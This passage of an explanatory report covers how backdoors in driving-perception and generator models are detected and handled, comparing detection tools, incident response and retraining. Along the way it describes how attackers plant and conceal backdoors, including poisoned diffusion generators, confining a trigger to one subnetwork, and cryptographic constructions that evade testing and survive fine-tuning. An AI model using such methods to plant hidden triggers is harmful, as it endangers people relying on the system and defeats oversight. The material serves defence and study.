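Suppose the masks for ten labels have a median size of 100 pixels and typically differ from it by 15. If the mask for one speed limit covers only 30 pixels, its anomaly index is about 3.1, which is above the threshold of 2 that Neural Cleanse uses to flag a label.

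Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers trained partly on pictures from their poisoned version of Stable Diffusion, and it flagged neither of the two patterns they had planted. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, and it probably missed these patterns because both spread faintly across the whole picture.

Fine-Pruning is a method for removing a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. It deletes the neurons that respond least to clean pictures, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them. Lu and colleagues found no amount of pruning that both stopped the attack and kept the classifier accurate. Pruning also failed on the image-to-image networks that Ding and colleagues poisoned.

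ELIJAH applies trigger reconstruction to diffusion models by searching for a pattern in the starting noise that steers the generator towards the attacker's picture. Aiken and colleagues adapted it to their traffic sign attack and ran five searches on each of three backdoored generators per dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | German signs | North American signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries, original setting | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
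| Recoveries, highest setting | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Bad pictures from ordinary noise | 13.3% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Bad pictures from recovered patterns, original setting | None recovered | 34% | 23% |
| Bad pictures from recovered patterns, highest setting | 46% | 73% | 50% |

*The settings control how strongly the search weights the inversion. The last two rows are averages over the successful searches, calculated from the figures of Aiken and colleagues.*

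The 15 out of 15 result partly reflects a lenient definition of success. A search counted as a recovery if its pattern produced bad pictures at a higher rate than the average for ordinary noise across the three generators. One of the German generators produced 21.9% bad pictures with ordinary noise, so a pattern that did nothing would usually have counted as a recovery there. The same is true of two of the three North American generators.

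Aiken and colleagues put more weight on the effort involved. ELIJAH searches one class at a time, and someone then has to inspect 512 pictures for each recovered pattern. With 43 classes and five searches per class, that is about 110,000 pictures. Inspecting the generator's ordinary output would take less work. If 6.2% of the pictures in the affected class carry a bright square that reviewers always notice, checking 50 pictures from each class, or 2,150 in all, gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. Reconstructing the pattern makes more sense when ordinary noise rarely sets off the backdoor.

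### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A team that regularly updates its own model can compare each new version with the previous one. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method that uses this comparison to look for backdoors without searching for a trigger. MIST runs both versions on the same clean test images. For each class, it makes a histogram of the values in a late layer of the network and measures how much the histogram changed between versions.

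To learn what a normal update looks like, the team simulates 15 clean ones. Each time, it trains a model on half of its trusted data and fine-tunes it on the other half. The real update gets the score

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x lists the changes for each class, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the changes in the simulated updates. The method flags the update if D² is higher than 99.9% of clean updates should produce, which for ten classes is about 29.6.

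Pasini and colleagues compared MIST with three tools that reconstruct triggers, using eight kinds of attack on four sets of pictures.

| Tool | Poisoned traffic sign models found | Clean traffic sign models wrongly flagged | Average accuracy, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 63 of 80 | 7 of 10 | 64% |
| ABS | 40 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 73% |
| FeatuRE | 45 of 80 | 2 of 10 | 75% |
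| MIST | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 95% |

These are the best results here for detecting a poisoned update, but the comparison favours MIST because it is the only one of the four methods that uses a trusted earlier version of the model. MIST was weakest on a repeating pattern like the one Lu and colleagues used, where it found 30 of 40 poisoned models across the four datasets, compared with 13 for Neural Cleanse.

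Accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because of false alarms, when the model had already gone through one more clean update. On traffic signs, the method flagged two of the ten clean models. A team that updates its model every month would therefore have to rebuild the reference often. If each simulated update of a large driving model cost $30,000, the 15 updates would cost $450,000.

MIST can't check a first download, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. It may also flag legitimate changes, such as the first batch of synthetic night scenes, because the simulated updates all draw on the same kind of data. The experiments used the default attack settings of a standard toolkit, so it isn't clear whether MIST would detect an attack with a much lower poison rate.

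### A backdoor in one configuration

Some neural networks contain many smaller subnetworks, up to 10¹⁹ of them, that share weights so that a car can switch between them as it drives. It might use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who controls the training can confine a backdoor to one subnetwork.

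The attacker trains the chosen subnetwork on poisoned pictures and penalises the backdoor in the others, more heavily the less they resemble the chosen one. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 75% to 99.6% of the time in the chosen subnetwork and at most 17% of the time in the others in the main comparison. Ordinary poisoning spread the backdoor to every subnetwork, so someone who can only add clips to the training data probably can't confine it to one.

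Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a tester would have to try 66 subnetworks on average to find an affected one, or 250 for the best-hidden version. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the tester would have to try about 200 or 750 respectively, assuming the test always detects an affected subnetwork.

However, the attack is useful only if the car sometimes runs the chosen subnetwork. A developer that limits the car to ten fixed configurations can test all ten and ignore the rest.

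### Tests that need no known trigger

A team can set aside real recordings that never pass through the simulator or the generator, and test every new model on them. This works well for finding poison that makes a model worse in general, but poorly for finding a backdoor. Suppose the set contains 5,000 riders, five of whom happen to carry the trigger, and a clean model misses 5% of all riders. Even if the backdoor hides all five, the number of misses rises only from about 250 to 255, while chance alone can easily move it by 15. Most of the work is labelling. At a minute per picture, 5,000 pictures take 83 hours, and the team can't use them for training.

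To measure how one supplier's clips affect a model, the team can train one model with the clips and another without them. It should replace the missing clips with similar ones from elsewhere. Otherwise the second model may, for example, perform worse at night because it was trained on fewer night scenes. The team then runs both models on the same unlabelled drives, and people review only the frames where their outputs differ.

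Two models trained on identical data also disagree sometimes, so the team should train several models with the supplier's clips and several without. If every model missed 2% of riders at random, all three models trained with the clips would miss a rider that all three trained without them detected only about eight times in a million. Real errors are less random, because dark or distant riders are hard for every model to detect, but this pattern would still be worth investigating.

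With eight suppliers, this takes 27 training runs, three for each supplier left out and three with all the data. At $20,000 a run, the total is $540,000. A smaller version of the model would be cheaper to train, though it might not learn the same backdoor. The team could also remove half the suspected suppliers at a time, which takes three rounds and 12 runs. Halving works only if a single supplier is responsible and the team already has a test that shows the fault.

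The comparison also fails if no frame contains the trigger. The trigger is most likely to appear in the supplier's own clips, so the team should run both sets of models on those too. Predictions from the models trained without the clips should differ from any false labels in them. Clean-label poisoning uses no false labels, but the team could test for it by pasting pieces of the supplier's images onto images of other classes and checking whether predictions change only for the models trained on the clips.

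Closed-loop simulation is good for testing objects that are rare on the road. The team takes one scene, such as the oncoming delivery rider at night, and changes one feature at a time. Eight jacket colours, six helmet colours, five kinds of bicycle or scooter, four distances and three light levels make 2,880 combinations. Ten runs of each, at 20 seconds per run, take 160 hours of computing, or about $480 at $3 an hour. Preparing the variations would cost more than running them. The team should use a simulator that shares no code or assets with the suspect pipeline.

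This test finds only triggers that resemble something the team thought to vary, so it would miss a faint pattern. But objects similar to the trigger also tend to activate a backdoor. The poisoned system of Shuai and colleagues failed about twice as often with even a rider in blue as the clean system did with the intended trigger. A couple of hundred scenes would usually reveal a gap that size, even if nobody had tried a yellow helmet.

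### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that all of these tests have a limit. Someone who trains a classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

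One backdoor construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The altered classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the secret key, a tester who can only feed in pictures has practically no chance of finding one that the original classifier would have treated differently. Even someone who has seen triggered pictures can't make a new one without the key. The guarantee against detection doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the network, since they might notice the added check.

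Another construction stays hidden even from someone with full access to the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden structure, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Detecting the structure would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

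A team therefore can't prove by testing alone that a model from an untrusted source is clean. The backdoors in the driving experiments may still be detectable, however. The stronger proof covers two kinds of simple network, not diffusion models or modern driving models. Both constructions also require control over how the model is built, and an attacker who supplies only clips, or the generator that makes them, can't directly set the downstream model's weights or random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning is unlikely to meet their definition of undetectable, because of methods such as spectral signatures.

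Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn which inputs contain the trigger. Planting such a backdoor requires training a model to learn this rule from labelled examples, and the defender can run the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

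Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's model recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all the positions in a way that resembles encryption, neither model did better than chance.

The result helps most after an incident, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and usually has none before then. Existing methods of reconstructing triggers can sometimes supply them. In Kaneko's tests, reconstruction worked as well as real examples when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, but usually failed when it consisted of ten. The proof does not cover clean-label attacks, such as Lu and colleagues' attack, where the information is in the pictures.

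Some defences try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that adds random noise to each input before classification, which can disrupt a faint trigger. The defender has to know roughly how large a change the attacker makes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. The noise would do little against a trigger such as a yellow helmet, which is large and visible.

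They also discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly. The customer would have to supply the random numbers used in training or check that they were really random. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than the training. A developer that trains its own model with its own random numbers gets much of the same protection.

Oblivious defence, an approach from 2025, removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko describes it as the natural choice when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger. An autonomous driving team would need to see it work on camera or lidar models before relying on it.

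### Responding to an alarm

An alarm may come from a test, a supplier's warning, or a car that drives straight at a rider. The security team should first copy the suspect clips, model weights, simulator build, settings and access logs to storage that the development team cannot change. It should also stop automatic deletion, since many systems discard logs after a month or two. Engineers should not delete the bad files straight away, because those files may contain the only examples of the trigger.

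Next, the team quarantines the source by blocking new deliveries from the supplier or stopping all jobs that use the suspect generator. It also revokes any passwords and access tokens that could have let the attacker in, including forgotten ones like the token in the Ultralytics attack. If an employee might be responsible, the team should limit who knows about the investigation until it has secured the logs.

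The provenance records then show which datasets, generators and driving models used the suspect material. If the records have gaps, the team should treat a model as affected until they can show that it isn't. The team also has to check the test suites for the same material.

The developer has to decide what to do about cars already on the road before the investigation is finished. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car meets one oncoming delivery rider at night per week, and one rider in 50 wears the kind of helmet that triggers the backdoor. The fleet has about three dangerous encounters a day, or about 40 during a two-week investigation.

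Whoever decides how to respond to an alarm needs to know whether any deployed model derives from the suspect data, whether the fault appears in closed-loop tests of the whole car, and whether another system, such as lidar or an onboard path check, would prevent a crash. The manager responsible for the launch date should not make this decision.

| What the team knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
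| No deployed model used the suspect data | Leave the cars running and finish the trace |
| A deployed model used it, but tests show no fault | Run more tests and watch closely for similar near misses |
| The fault appears only under known conditions, such as at night | Stop driving in those conditions, or put a safety driver in each car |
| The fault could cause a crash and nobody knows what sets it off | Take the cars off the road, or return to an older model |

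*These are judgements, and a company should agree its own version before it needs one.*

Returning to an older model is quick, but the team must first check that it predates the tampering. If the developer doesn't operate the cars itself, it has to tell the companies that do. In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days.

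### Why fine-tuning may not be enough

The cheapest repair is to fine-tune the affected model on clean data. It often fails because clean data gives the model little reason to change. Training adjusts each weight w by a small step against the gradient of the error L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

If part of the network responds only to the trigger, and no clean picture contains the trigger, that part has no effect on the error during fine-tuning on clean pictures. Its gradient is therefore zero and its weights don't change. Real backdoors are rarely so separate from the rest of the network, so fine-tuning usually weakens them somewhat, as extra training did with one of Liu and colleagues' game-playing agents.

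An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can persist through any such training by gradient descent, the standard method.

If the team knows the trigger, it can add examples that show the correct behaviour, such as riders in yellow helmets who stay on the road. This is a reasonable temporary repair, but the attacker may have planted more than one trigger, and the new examples would correct only the one the team found.

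It is safer to go back to weights from before the tampering and retrain without the suspect material. If the pretrained weights are suspect, the team needs different ones. The team also has to close the attacker's way in before retraining, or the attacker may poison the new model too.

The new model needs the full set of release tests, because removing a supplier's clips can make it worse at whatever those clips were meant to teach. It also has to pass the test that raised the alarm. The team should rerun that test on the old model to confirm that it still detects the fault. If the new model never shows the fault in 300 triggered scenes, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate in such scenes is below 1%.

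Zero failures may be an unrealistic target for a world model. The clean system in the rider experiment failed 12.5% of the time, so a repaired one should fail about 25 times in 200 triggered scenes, give or take nine. If it fails 50 times, the backdoor may still be there. About 25 failures would mean the tampering is probably gone, but the system still wouldn't be fit to drive because it would lose one rider in eight.
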